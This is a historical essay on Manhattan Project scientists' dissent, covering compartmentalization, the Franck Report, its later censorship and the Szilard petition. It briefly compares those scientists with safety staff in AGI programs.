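# Scientists' dissent in the Manhattan Project and what it teaches safety staff in AGI programs

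## What was the Manhattan Project, and who in it could speak to whom?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942, universities and industrial firms did most of the work, and by the end of the war it had cost about $2.2 billion. It is a standard example of a crash program, a project given exceptional money and priority to reach one goal as fast as possible. In the summer of 1945 some of its scientists, most of them at a laboratory in Chicago, objected in writing to dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. Few people in the project could discuss their work beyond their own team, and fewer still could reach anyone who made decisions about the war.

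### The fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. The splitting, which physicists soon called fission, releases energy and throws out more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, and an unchecked chain reaction is an explosion. Physicists who had fled Europe saw what this might mean in Hitler's hands. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. It told Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and urged the government to support the research, as Einstein believed Germany was already doing. (Six years later Szilard organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan.)

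Roosevelt approved the first uranium research that October because he thought the United States could not risk letting only Hitler have such a weapon, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's short official history (Gosling, 2010). The fear was mistaken, since German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. But American intelligence about them was poor, and the Allies learned the truth only in 1944, from an intelligence team called the Alsos mission. Someone who joined the project in 1943 believed it was a race, which was reasonable on the evidence then available.

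### Four sites and one line of command

A bomb needed either uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, an element that reactors make from ordinary uranium. The project pursued both. Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab) worked out how to make plutonium, and Enrico Fermi's team there produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2, 1942. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 from natural uranium. Three large reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

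The Met Lab in Chicago did its largest task early in the project. The Army put the chemical company DuPont in charge of the production plants, which disappointed the Met Lab's scientists. The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, almost a year before a bomb was ready. Two months before the reactor started, people at the Met Lab had written a paper on the international control of atomic energy. They had less left to build than their colleagues in New Mexico and perhaps more time to think about what came next.

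Civilian committees of scientists ran the early research. When the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction in 1942, scientists moved, in Gosling's description, from the dominant role to a supporting one. The line of command after that was short:

- The director of a laboratory, such as the physicist Arthur Compton in Chicago, answered to the Army's district engineer. From August 1943 this was Colonel Kenneth Nichols, at Oak Ridge.
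- Nichols answered to General Leslie Groves, who commanded the whole project from Washington. In practice the two divided the work, with Nichols handling administrative matters and Groves much of the rest.
- Groves answered to the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, and to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson.
- Stimson answered to the President.

This line was also the official channel, the chain of superiors an objection must pass through to reach the person who decides. A second route ran through Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's wartime research office. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves recalled that Bush saw Roosevelt from time to time. As far as Groves knew, this was the only communication with the President about the project, apart from Bush's talks with Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins. Bush had also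 helped set up a Military Policy Committee over Groves, with members from the Army, the Navy and his own office, in the hope of giving scientists better access to decisions. But Bush was one of the project's founders and managers, so a dissenter who went to him instead of Groves was still appealing to someone with a large stake in the bomb's success.

Groves did meet the Chicago scientists. He usually stopped in Chicago on his train journeys west, spent most of a day at the university and had his local officer invite ten or twelve people to lunch at a downtown hotel. The lunches were meant to build goodwill. He explained in another interview in the Voices of the Manhattan Project archive that nobody could talk about the project at them because a hotel dining room is a public place.

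### What a chemist in Chicago could know

Compartmentalization was the rule of telling each worker only what his or her task required. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* shows that civilian science administrators under Bush adopted it in 1940, partly to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. Groves inherited the rule and called it "the very heart of security", and scientists on the project usually blamed him for it. The Army extended it from the laboratories to nearly everything else, including blueprints, equipment orders and purchases of raw materials.

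According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, people could have information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. The regulations also called for small teams that each worked on their own phase of the work and did not inspect or discuss the work of others.

Under the rules, a chemist working on plutonium separation at the Met Lab, for example, could discuss his job only with the supervisors the Army had designated. He could not ask the group down the corridor what it was doing. He also needed Groves's permission for every trip to another site, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

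An agreement that Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer made in June 1943 restricted what the chemist could learn from Los Alamos. The two laboratories could exchange only data that helped the work at both. The agreement listed the people at each site who could exchange it, and they had to use formal reports, secret letters or arranged visits. For the most sensitive matters, the only channel was a visit to Chicago by Oppenheimer or a designated group leader. The agreement barred any exchange about production reactors, military weapons or the schedules of the various developments. The chemist therefore couldn't request data from Los Alamos unless he was on the list, and even a listed colleague had no authorized way to ask when the bomb would be ready. Shortly before the first test, the project cut off all telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, and Szilard guessed from this that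 a test was near.

The chemist also could not take a worry to his congressman, because Groves applied the rule to members of Congress and the executive branch, whatever their rank. By the summer of 1944 Stimson and Bush had briefed seven congressional leaders to get funding, and those leaders told almost none of their colleagues. The chemist could not go to the newspapers either, because their editors had agreed to print nothing about atomic energy, and Army censors read some 370 papers to check that they complied.

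Scientists broke these rules, often on purpose. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that men from other sites would come to his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know, asking only that he not reveal to the Army who had told him. He said Los Alamos learned of a useful Navy method of enriching uranium only because at least two scientists had broken the rules, and that the laboratory officially studied the method only after it had learned of it this way. He also blamed compartmentalization for a delay of about eighteen months in recognizing that uranium-235 could be produced in quantity. Szilard was not a neutral witness, but milder men also worried about lost time, including Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, and Compton. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia at Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss one another's problems.

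The Army had good reason to be cautious, especially in Chicago. By early 1944 a Soviet agent had made contacts among Met Lab employees, and he obtained considerable technical information before the FBI found out in April. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), drawing on the project's declassified history, reports more than 1,500 leak investigations across the whole project. James Franck, the physicist who chaired the Chicago committee that wrote the best-known warning of 1945, conceded in September of that year that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and had needed to be, but he said it had come at a "stiff price" in lost time and talent.

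Secrecy had uses besides keeping out spies. Groves testified in 1954 that if he had told the leading scientists about the whole project, they would have drifted from one interesting problem to another and neglected their own. Nichols said in 1950 that a Manhattan-style organization needed its degree of secrecy "to avoid interference". Quist cautiously reads this as a sign that Groves wanted to shield his command from outsiders as well as from the enemy. This matters for dissent because a rule meant to protect a commander from interference might well stop a chemist from writing to the Secretary of War, while a rule meant only to keep information from the Germans need not.

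### What he could not learn about the war

Technical secrets leaked between laboratories because scientists passed them to other scientists. Military plans did not reach scientists like Szilard this way, because the people who knew them were mostly in Washington and had no reason to visit him.

The choice of target is the clearest case. Officials had discussed Germany as a first target, and apparently rejected it, by May 1943. David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant and the wartime historian of Los Alamos, said decades later that the scientists had no idea of this. *Always the Target*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, reports from interviews that neither he nor John Simpson, a group leader at the Met Lab, could remember scientists talking about targets until well into 1945. Memories that old deserve some caution, but they fit what Groves wrote in a report for President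 Harry Truman's briefing in April 1945, that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan." Officials could race Germany to a bomb and still plan to drop it on Japan, but the scientists had heard only about the race.

*The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, shows what officials in Washington were reading or debating that spring and summer. The material included decoded Japanese diplomatic cables, staff papers on how an invasion or a Soviet attack might end the war, and the minutes of a Target Committee that wanted to bomb large urban areas. A few project scientists helped that committee with blast calculations, but the Met Lab's chemists and physicists had no such access. They could estimate what the weapon would do and how soon another country might build one, but they could not tell whether Japan was close to surrender, when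 an invasion would begin, or how many casualties it would cause. Officials could therefore accurately dismiss them as uninformed about the war, because the officials had kept this information from them.

### From the Einstein letter to Hiroshima

Most of these dates follow Gosling.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2, 1939 | Einstein writes to Roosevelt. |
| December 7, 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; Germany declares war on the United States four days later. |
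| January 19, 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of an atomic bomb. |
| September 17, 1942 | The Army puts Groves in charge. |
| December 2, 1942 | Fermi's team achieves a chain reaction in Chicago. |
| March 1943 | Scientists begin arriving at Los Alamos. |
| April 12, 1945 | Roosevelt dies. Stimson and Groves brief Truman on April 25. |
| May 7, 1945 | Germany surrenders. The original reason for the project is gone. |
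| May 31–June 1, 1945 | The Interim Committee recommends using the bomb on Japan without warning. |
| June 1945 | Franck's committee in Chicago proposes a demonstration first. |
| July 1945 | Szilard circulates his petition. Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb on July 16. |
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| August 14, 1945 | Japan surrenders. |

The work did not slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had left the previous December, once he was convinced that Germany was no longer a nuclear threat, and the project forbade him to discuss his decision with his colleagues. Szilard turned against the bomb after the surrender, probably because the danger he had warned about in 1939 no longer existed. Groves, who detested him, believed he wanted to make a name for himself.

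### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up a mostly civilian group to advise him on the bomb. He called it the Interim Committee because it was to last only until a permanent body replaced it. Stimson chaired it, and his assistant George Harrison was his alternate. The other members were Bush, James Conant (president of Harvard and Bush's deputy in the atomic work), Karl Compton (president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arthur's brother), Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became Secretary of State.

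The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the committee's task, which was to study wartime controls and later publicity, and to make recommendations on postwar research, controls and legislation. The written task does not mention whether to drop the bomb on a city, but the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* describes wartime use as part of the committee's charge, and the committee did make a recommendation on it. Arthur Compton thought it "a foregone conclusion" from the start that the bomb would be used. Groves said the committee existed less to give advice than to show the public and other nations that the military had not decided alone.

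Four physicists formed the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel: Arthur Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory behind one of the uranium separation methods. They gave technical advice and were supposed to connect the scientists with the policymakers. They could tell their colleagues that the committee had met and that the panel was free to present views to it on any part of the subject. The museum's account adds that officials wanted the panel to calm discontent among the scientists, although its two examples of that discontent, the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, both came after the panel was formed. The panel's June report, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. Scientists at the Met Lab had to reach the Interim Committee through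 Arthur Compton, who was also in charge of the laboratory's work.

### AGI programs and their safety staff

An AGI program is an effort by a company or government to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Its safety staff are employed to find and reduce the dangers of the systems it builds. Some of them work on catastrophic risk, the danger of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. People compare them with the scientists of 1945 because both groups understood a powerful technology from the inside while others decided what to do with it, and both worked in a hurried, secretive project with a rival to beat. The comparison would be closer if a government ran the AGI program, because the Manhattan Project's security rules became a template for later secret programs. One difference is that safety staff are paid to worry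 about the consequences of the technology. That was not part of the job at the Met Lab, from which the Army wanted plutonium.

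## What did the Franck Report argue, and who read it?

On June 2, 1945, Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab's staff on the Interim Committee's findings. The briefing led to a flurry of activity, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, a page from a government history of the project. Seven members of the laboratory formed a committee on the bomb's political and social problems and finished a secret sixteen-page report on June 11.

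James Franck, the chairman, was a refugee from Germany who had won the 1925 Nobel Prize in physics. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Rabinowitch wrote the draft, but he later credited Franck and Szilard with its best-known feature, the emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

### Why secrecy, ore and a bigger stockpile would not be enough

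*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opened by disclaiming any authority on national or international policy. Franck and his colleagues thought they had to speak because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not. They wrote that scientists had usually found some protection against the weapons they invented but could promise none this time, so protection would have to come from politics. Most of the report argues that nothing else would work.

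The Franck Report argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for a few years at most. British scientists already knew the basic science as well as the Americans did, and French physicists could catch up quickly. Soviet physicists had understood the main facts by 1940 and could retrace the American steps however hard the Army tried to hide them. Secrecy would be harder to keep in peacetime, because the people who knew most would scatter to universities and continue related research.

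The United States could not corner the uranium supply either. Friendly powers controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, and the committee thought a large deposit would very likely turn up there. This argument challenged General Groves's plan, though the committee may not have known it. Groves was secretly trying to gain control of the world's supplies of thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that Groves thought controlling ores mattered even more than secrecy for keeping an American monopoly.

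The committee thought a large American lead in bombs might make an attack on the United States more likely. American industry could probably maintain such a lead if it kept producing at full capacity in peacetime, but a country that expected to be outgunned would be tempted to strike first. It could hide bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together, while the United States would have to retaliate by air against an enemy whose factories and people might be spread over a huge territory.

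This part of the argument has held up least well. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and one likely reason is that the United States and the Soviet Union later built forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. The committee assumed that retaliation would be weak and gave little thought to what would happen if both sides could retaliate strongly.

If secrecy, control of uranium ore and a larger stock of bombs all failed, the committee saw only two ways to protect the country. The government could break up the big cities and disperse their people and industries, which the members admitted would be extremely difficult. Or it could reach an international agreement backed by real inspection. Under such an agreement, an international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that nobody could separate enough for bombs, which would also rule out nuclear power.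 Or the board could allow unlimited production and track every pound mined. For this looser system, the committee mentioned diluting the finished material with other isotopes, so that it could still fuel a power plant but would take two or three years of development work to purify for a bomb.

### Checking the arithmetic

The Franck Report bases its case for dispersing the cities on a calculation about bombs "ten years hence". A bomb with 20 kilograms of active material, detonated at 6 percent efficiency, would equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about 3 square miles of a city. A country that could use 10 tons of atomic explosive in a surprise attack could then destroy 500 square miles or more.

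The first step is right. Six percent of 20 kilograms is 1.2 kilograms of material that actually splits. Each kilogram that splits releases roughly as much energy as 17,500 tons of TNT, which gives

1.2 × 17,500 = 21,000 tons.

A bomb of that size could plausibly destroy three square miles, a circle with a radius of about one mile. Ten tons of explosive would make about 500 such bombs, which together could destroy 1,500 square miles. The committee claimed only a third of that, 500 square miles, as its minimum. It did not explain the margin, but caution was sensible because some bombs would fail, miss or hit areas that others had destroyed.

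The committee then asked whether the United States could spread itself so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. It gave the country's area as about six million square miles, but the forty-eight states of 1945 covered about three million, or some 3.6 million with Alaska. The error does little harm to the argument, because 500 square miles is a tiny share of the country on either figure, one part in 12,000 on the committee's and one part in 6,000 on the correct one. The main difficulty was that so much of American industry was concentrated in a hundred blocks of five square miles each, and moving it would have been very expensive whatever the country's area.

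The original report also gives inconsistent figures for the larger bombs it expected within ten years. In the body, a bomb weighing under a ton could destroy "over ten square miles", but in the summary it could destroy more than five.

The report's most serious error was its prediction of how soon powerful bombs would exist. Groves had already told Stimson in April that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT "now", and ultimately perhaps 100,000 (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). The Nagasaki bomb, dropped 59 days after the report was finished, had a yield of about 21,000 tons, according to Burr's collection. The committee had not expected a bomb that powerful until 1955. Compartmentalization probably explains the mistake, which weakened the report in two ways. The members understated the danger they were warning about, and they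 told the government that the first bombs would be small and inefficient and might not break Japan's will to fight. An official who had seen Groves's estimate had reason to discount both claims.

### The same advice from opposite assumptions

Franck's committee did not know whether the great powers could agree to control the bomb, so it worked out what the United States should do in either case.

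The Franck Report argued that an international agreement on nuclear weapons would depend on trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would damage. The committee thought even allies would be deeply shocked. Other countries would have little reason to believe that the United States wanted to abolish a weapon it had built in secret and dropped without warning. The members compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had in large quantities and did not use. Recent polls had shown that Americans would oppose using gas even if it shortened the war in the Pacific, and the committee thought they might feel the same about the bomb if they knew what it did.

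The Franck Report proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. America could then tell the world that it had such a weapon, had not used it, and was ready to give it up if others would. The committee accepted that the bomb might later be used on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps only after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a certain region.

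If no agreement was possible, the committee reasoned, the United States would be in an arms race and would want it to start as late as possible. The members expected the country to have a really substantial stockpile in five or six years, after a second stage of production in which fissionable material would breed more of itself from thorium and ordinary uranium. Until then, they thought it better to leave other governments guessing whether a bomb would work at all, so in that case they advised against even a demonstration. But if Congress would not pay for further work without seeing a bomb go off, they thought waiting might be a mistake, because enough information might leak to start the race anyway.

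The report recommended its famous demonstration only for the hopeful case. In both cases, the committee advised against attacking Japan early and without warning. This made the argument strong, because a reader could accept the conclusion without sharing the members' hopes for world government.

The Franck Report's argument has two weaknesses. First, waiting for the second stage would have been in vain, because breeding never became an important source of American bomb material and the arsenal grew with the methods the project already had. Second, the committee conceded that sudden use might save American lives and said that the loss of confidence abroad "may" outweigh this, but it did not estimate how many lives, and could not have done so well without the military's plans. Anyone who believed that the bomb would save a great many soldiers in the next few months could accept everything the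 committee wrote about the arms race and still want to use the bomb.

### Three or four years

The report's most quoted prediction is that, without an agreement, the nuclear arms race would be under way "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It estimated that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even.

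The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The committee was very nearly right if overcoming the head start meant having a bomb, which seems the natural reading. Its longer forecast was less accurate, at least if drawing even meant having as many weapons, because the Soviet stockpile was still far smaller than the American one in 1955.

The shorter forecast was also fairly close to official opinion. After meeting the industrialists who had built the production plants, the Interim Committee put the American lead over the Soviet Union in production facilities at three to ten years, Gosling reports. It made this estimate on June 1, before Franck's committee had started writing. Officials seem to have become less concerned later. Gordon Arneson, who had been the Interim Committee's secretary, told Johnson (1990), in *R. Gordon Arneson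 Oral History Interview*, that in late 1945 he and his colleagues did not worry much about anyone else getting the bomb soon.

Franck's committee was right about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb partly because of espionage. The committee had based its forecast on what good physicists could work out for themselves. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed it. If spying saved the Soviet project a year or two, unaided work would have taken five or six years, longer than the committee forecast.

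Soviet spying supports the committee's claim that secrecy could not last, but it badly weakens the advice for the pessimistic case. Waiting was meant to keep rivals uncertain, and Stalin's government had agents inside the project and already knew that the Americans were building a bomb. Holding the bomb back in the summer of 1945 might have made the Soviet effort less urgent, since Hiroshima showed what the weapon could do, but it could not have kept the Soviet Union out of a race it had already entered. The argument for the optimistic case is weakened less, because an agreement still needed trust. But the Soviet government knew its ally was hiding the bomb from it, so it had some grounds for distrust before any bomb fell.

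### From Chicago to Stimson's office

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12 to give it to Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides told him that the secretary was out of town, which was untrue. Franck left the report with an assistant instead.

Compton attached a cover note to Stimson, for the attention of the secretary's assistant George Harrison. He urged Stimson to study the report but argued against it. He thought it left out "the probable net saving of many lives" and overlooked that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

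Compton's first criticism was only partly fair. The report did mention saving American lives, in the same sentence that suggested other losses might be greater, but it did not try to weigh the two. His second was a serious objection, because a demonstration on an island would show the world an explosion but not what the bomb did to people. Compton evidently thought the fear created by a ruined city would do more for peace.

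In *False Dissenters*, Kirstein (2001) calls two summaries of the committee's position inaccurate and thinks they helped create a myth that the scientists had opposed any use of the bomb. Compton's note said the committee wanted a firm international agreement to outlaw the bomb's use in war, but left out the conditions under which it would have accepted an attack on Japan. Harrison also omitted the conditions when he wrote to Stimson on June 26 that the scientists opposed using the bomb "against any enemy country at this time".

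Kirstein is right about Compton's omission but somewhat hard on Harrison, whose words "at this time" do leave room for later use. But the omission mattered in both summaries. Neither made clear to the secretary that the request was to show the weapon first, consult other governments and give Japan an ultimatum. A busy secretary would have found that harder to dismiss than a request never to use a weapon that had cost two billion dollars.

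The museum's historians are uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report. The arms control specialist Michael Krepon wrote in *The Franck Report* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) that Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found the report's recommendations unpersuasive, which suggests that they had considered them. According to Burr, Harrison reminded Stimson of the scientists' objections in a June 26 memorandum that summarized the report's basic arguments. It is safest to conclude that Stimson knew of the report by late June, perhaps earlier, through someone else's summary. There is no good evidence that he read the sixteen-page report itself, and none of these accounts describes it reaching Truman.

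The committee heard nothing back. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that he and his colleagues "were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall" and that they could write or talk to Washington without ever getting a reaction.

### The Scientific Panel's answer

The report drew a response of a kind, though not one addressed to Chicago. On June 16, the four physicists of the Scientific Panel sent Stimson the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which Oppenheimer signed for all of them. It began with two aims that could conflict. The first use of the bomb should promote good international relations, but the United States also had an obligation to use the weapons to help save American lives.

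The panel told Stimson that its colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted to save lives through immediate military use. They believed this would also improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel was closer to the second group. It said it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

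The panel's case was better than its critics sometimes allow. In mid-June nobody had tested a bomb, and only a few would be ready that summer. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's office for scientific information, officials objected that the demonstration bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move prisoners of war into the announced area, and that a later attack would have lost its shock. A dud before an invited audience could well have encouraged the Japanese military to fight on.

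Franck's committee had also given the panel an argument against a demonstration when it wrote that the first bombs might not break Japan's will even if they fell on a Japanese target. If bombing a city might not persuade Japan's leaders, bombing a barren island was less likely to. And the belief that preventing war mattered more than controlling one weapon was a considered view, held by people who had thought about the bomb for years.

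But the panel judged the demonstration by whether it would end the war, while Franck's committee mainly wanted to hold it before the United Nations to help secure a postwar agreement on controlling the bomb. Someone could believe that no demonstration would make Japan surrender and still support one for the sake of that agreement. The two groups really disagreed about how much longer a war it was right to risk for a better chance of controlling the bomb. In its two pages, the panel said which side its members were on but did not otherwise discuss this trade-off, or mention the argument that early use would be unwise even if control was hopeless. It described the advocates of a demonstration simply as people who wanted to outlaw the weapon, much as Compton had in his cover note four days before.

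The Chicago scientists depended on Compton to reach the Interim Committee, but he disagreed with them. He forwarded the report with his objections and then joined the panel in recommending the opposite, though he may well have been sincere at each step.

The panel and many of the Chicago scientists agreed on one point. The panel advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking them for suggestions on how to cooperate.

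### What was the Interim Committee for?

By the time Franck boarded his train, the Interim Committee had already given its advice. On May 31 its members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers and with workers' houses close around it. On June 1 they recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson told Truman so on June 6, five days before the report was finished. On June 21, with the Scientific Panel's paper in hand, the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation. It accepted part of the panel's advice about allies and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon at the coming conference in Potsdam. Harrison's summary of the scientists' objections reached Stimson only after this second decision. (Ralph Bard, the committee's Navy member, did come out for warning Japan at the end of the month.)

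If Groves was right that the Interim Committee existed mainly for appearances, the Franck Report went to people who could not have changed the outcome even if they had agreed with it.

The recollections of Arneson, who attended the meetings and kept the minutes, support him. In the interview with Johnson, Arneson said that Stimson did not ask the committee for its opinion on use, because Stimson regarded that as a question for himself and General Marshall to take to the President. But Arneson was speaking 44 years later, and his own papers from 1945 make the matter less clear. His memoranda to Harrison of June 6 and June 25, both in Burr's collection, list the committee's decisions on targets, timing and warning. Stimson also presented the advice to Truman as the Interim Committee's recommendation.

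Groves had reason to remember the committee as powerless, since he always maintained that the bomb's use had never been in doubt. Probably the members did advise on its use, but nobody in authority was waiting for that advice to decide whether to go ahead. They did influence secondary questions, such as what to tell Stalin. The Franck Report, which addressed whether to attack a city without warning, therefore came late and went to a group that had treated the matter as nearly settled from its first discussions.

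Stimson was already aware of these issues. Bush and Conant had warned him in September 1944 about the limits of secrecy and the danger of an arms race. On June 6 he told Truman that he worried about what bombing cities was doing to America's reputation, a concern close to Franck's about trust. But he also called the bomb a "master card" for dealing with Moscow. Burr cites the historian Martin Sherwin's observation that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack to shock the Russians. Another copy of the report would not have settled their disagreement about the effect of that shock. The committee thought it would ruin the chance of an agreement, while officials hoped it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

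### What the censor removed in 1946

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report. Chicago's atomic scientists were campaigning for a law to put atomic energy under civilian control. The officer who passed on the request believed they wanted to show that they had seen the political problems before the bombs fell. The Manhattan Project's censors told Rabinowitch to make eight changes. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he edited, printed the altered text in May.

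Some of the changes had a technical justification. The censors removed references to thorium, probably because Groves was secretly trying to buy it. They also changed a comparison with the German rocket bomb from "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand times". Neither number was accurate, since a German rocket carried about a ton of explosive and the bomb of 1945 was equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. A million times would mean a bomb equal to a million tons, and Wellerstein suspects the censors thought this came too close to hinting at the hydrogen bomb.

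Other deletions had nothing to do with technology:

- The censors cut the sentence in which the committee called the way the bomb was first revealed a matter of "great, perhaps fateful importance".
- They cut the warning that surprise use might destroy the chances of an international agreement, which was the center of the committee's optimistic case.
- They cut the closing appeal to treat the bomb's use as long-range national policy instead of military expediency.
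- Where the committee had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", they substituted a phrase about considerations of military tactics. Wellerstein wonders whether this was simple irritation.

The *Bulletin* also omits the long passage about a second stage of production, although the list of changes mentions only one word of it. Readers in 1946 therefore read weakened versions of both halves of the argument while Congress was debating who should control atomic energy at home and American officials were drafting a plan for international control. Wellerstein thinks the secrecy was mostly political, and it is hard to find another explanation for the sentences on trust. The altered text was still in use in 2011, when Krepon quoted a version with the censor's "thousand" on Arms Control Wonk.

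A censor inked out one sentence of the report and typed over it with rows of x's, leaving it unreadable for decades. It followed the committee's explanation that fear of Germany had driven scientists to build the bomb. In it, the committee feared that early use without warning might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany". Wellerstein made out the sentence in 2014 from an original in the National Archives, though he was not completely certain of the word "nascent".

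## What did the Szilard petition ask for, and where did it stop?

Three weeks after Franck took his report to Washington, Leo Szilard began collecting signatures in Chicago for a petition to President Truman. The Franck Report had argued mostly from the national interest. Szilard had helped write it, but he also wanted to put the moral objection to the President himself. Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, told colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos that the chance of influencing events might be small, but that it mattered for scientists to go on record. Many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's acts, he wrote, although those Germans would have risked their lives by doing so. The scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge. (He may have underrated his own risk. Groves (1945), in *Groves Seeks Evidence,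 July 4, 1945*, wrote to a British official that same day for information on how far Szilard could keep a secret.)

Szilard left the arms race out of this first text. He thought arguments of expediency could support either side and needed a fuller analysis of the postwar world than a short petition could hold. His papers at the University of California, San Diego, include drafts of a separate letter to Stimson that did discuss the arms race and gave much the same warnings as the Franck Report.

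### The July 3 and July 17 versions

Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed the July 3 version of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945). In the body, they told Truman that destroying Japanese cities might be effective, but that they could not justify it in the present circumstances, "at least not unless" the United States had announced its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. If Japan still refused, the United States might have to re-examine its position. In the last paragraph, they left out this condition and asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war.

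Two weeks later Szilard had a new text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). It was about as long as the old one and kept much of its wording, but it differed in these places:

| Subject | July 3 | July 17 |
|---|---|---|
| What Truman should order | No atomic bombs in the present phase of the war | No atomic bombs in this war unless Japan knows the detailed public terms and has refused them; even then, a decision that weighs the moral responsibilities |
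| If Japan refuses the terms | The United States might re-examine its position | The United States might, in certain circumstances, have to use the bomb |
| The bombing of Japanese cities already under way | Ruthless, and the same method that Americans condemned when Germany bombed England | No mention |
| Rival powers with atomic bombs | No mention | A continuous danger to the cities of every nation, which the United States has a duty to prevent |

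Kirstein thinks the two versions differ in tone but hardly in substance, because both left room for using the bomb after Japan had refused known terms. He is right that neither was a pacifist document, but only the July 17 version included that condition in the request itself. An official who read only the last paragraph of the July 3 version would have seen a plain appeal not to use the bomb for the time being. Compton later described that version as an outright rejection of the bomb, which misrepresented the body of the text but had some basis in its closing request.

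Szilard rewrote the petition to get more signatures after colleagues objected to its wording. An amendment from Oak Ridge suggests what bothered some of them. On July 13, eighteen scientists there wrote that they agreed with the July 3 version in essence but wanted to replace its last paragraph with one that listed the conditions for using the bomb. Szilard's July 17 version had a new last paragraph that did much the same, though it's not clear that he had seen their amendment.

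The petition gained some signatures and lost others when it was rewritten. Szilard's notes name 21 of the 59 people who signed the July 3 version. Six of those 21, including the chemist Warren Johnson and the physicist Karl Darrow, are missing from the list of 70 who signed on July 17. So at most 53 of the original signers signed again, and at least 17 of the 70 were new. The six may have disliked the milder text, or they may have been away that week.

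Szilard's own opinion had not softened. On August 13, a week after Hiroshima, he drafted another message to Truman, in which he called further bombing of Japanese civilians "a flagrant violation of our own moral standards" and again brought up the German raids on England. He had evidently cut that comparison in July because it cost him signatures or because he thought it would offend the President.

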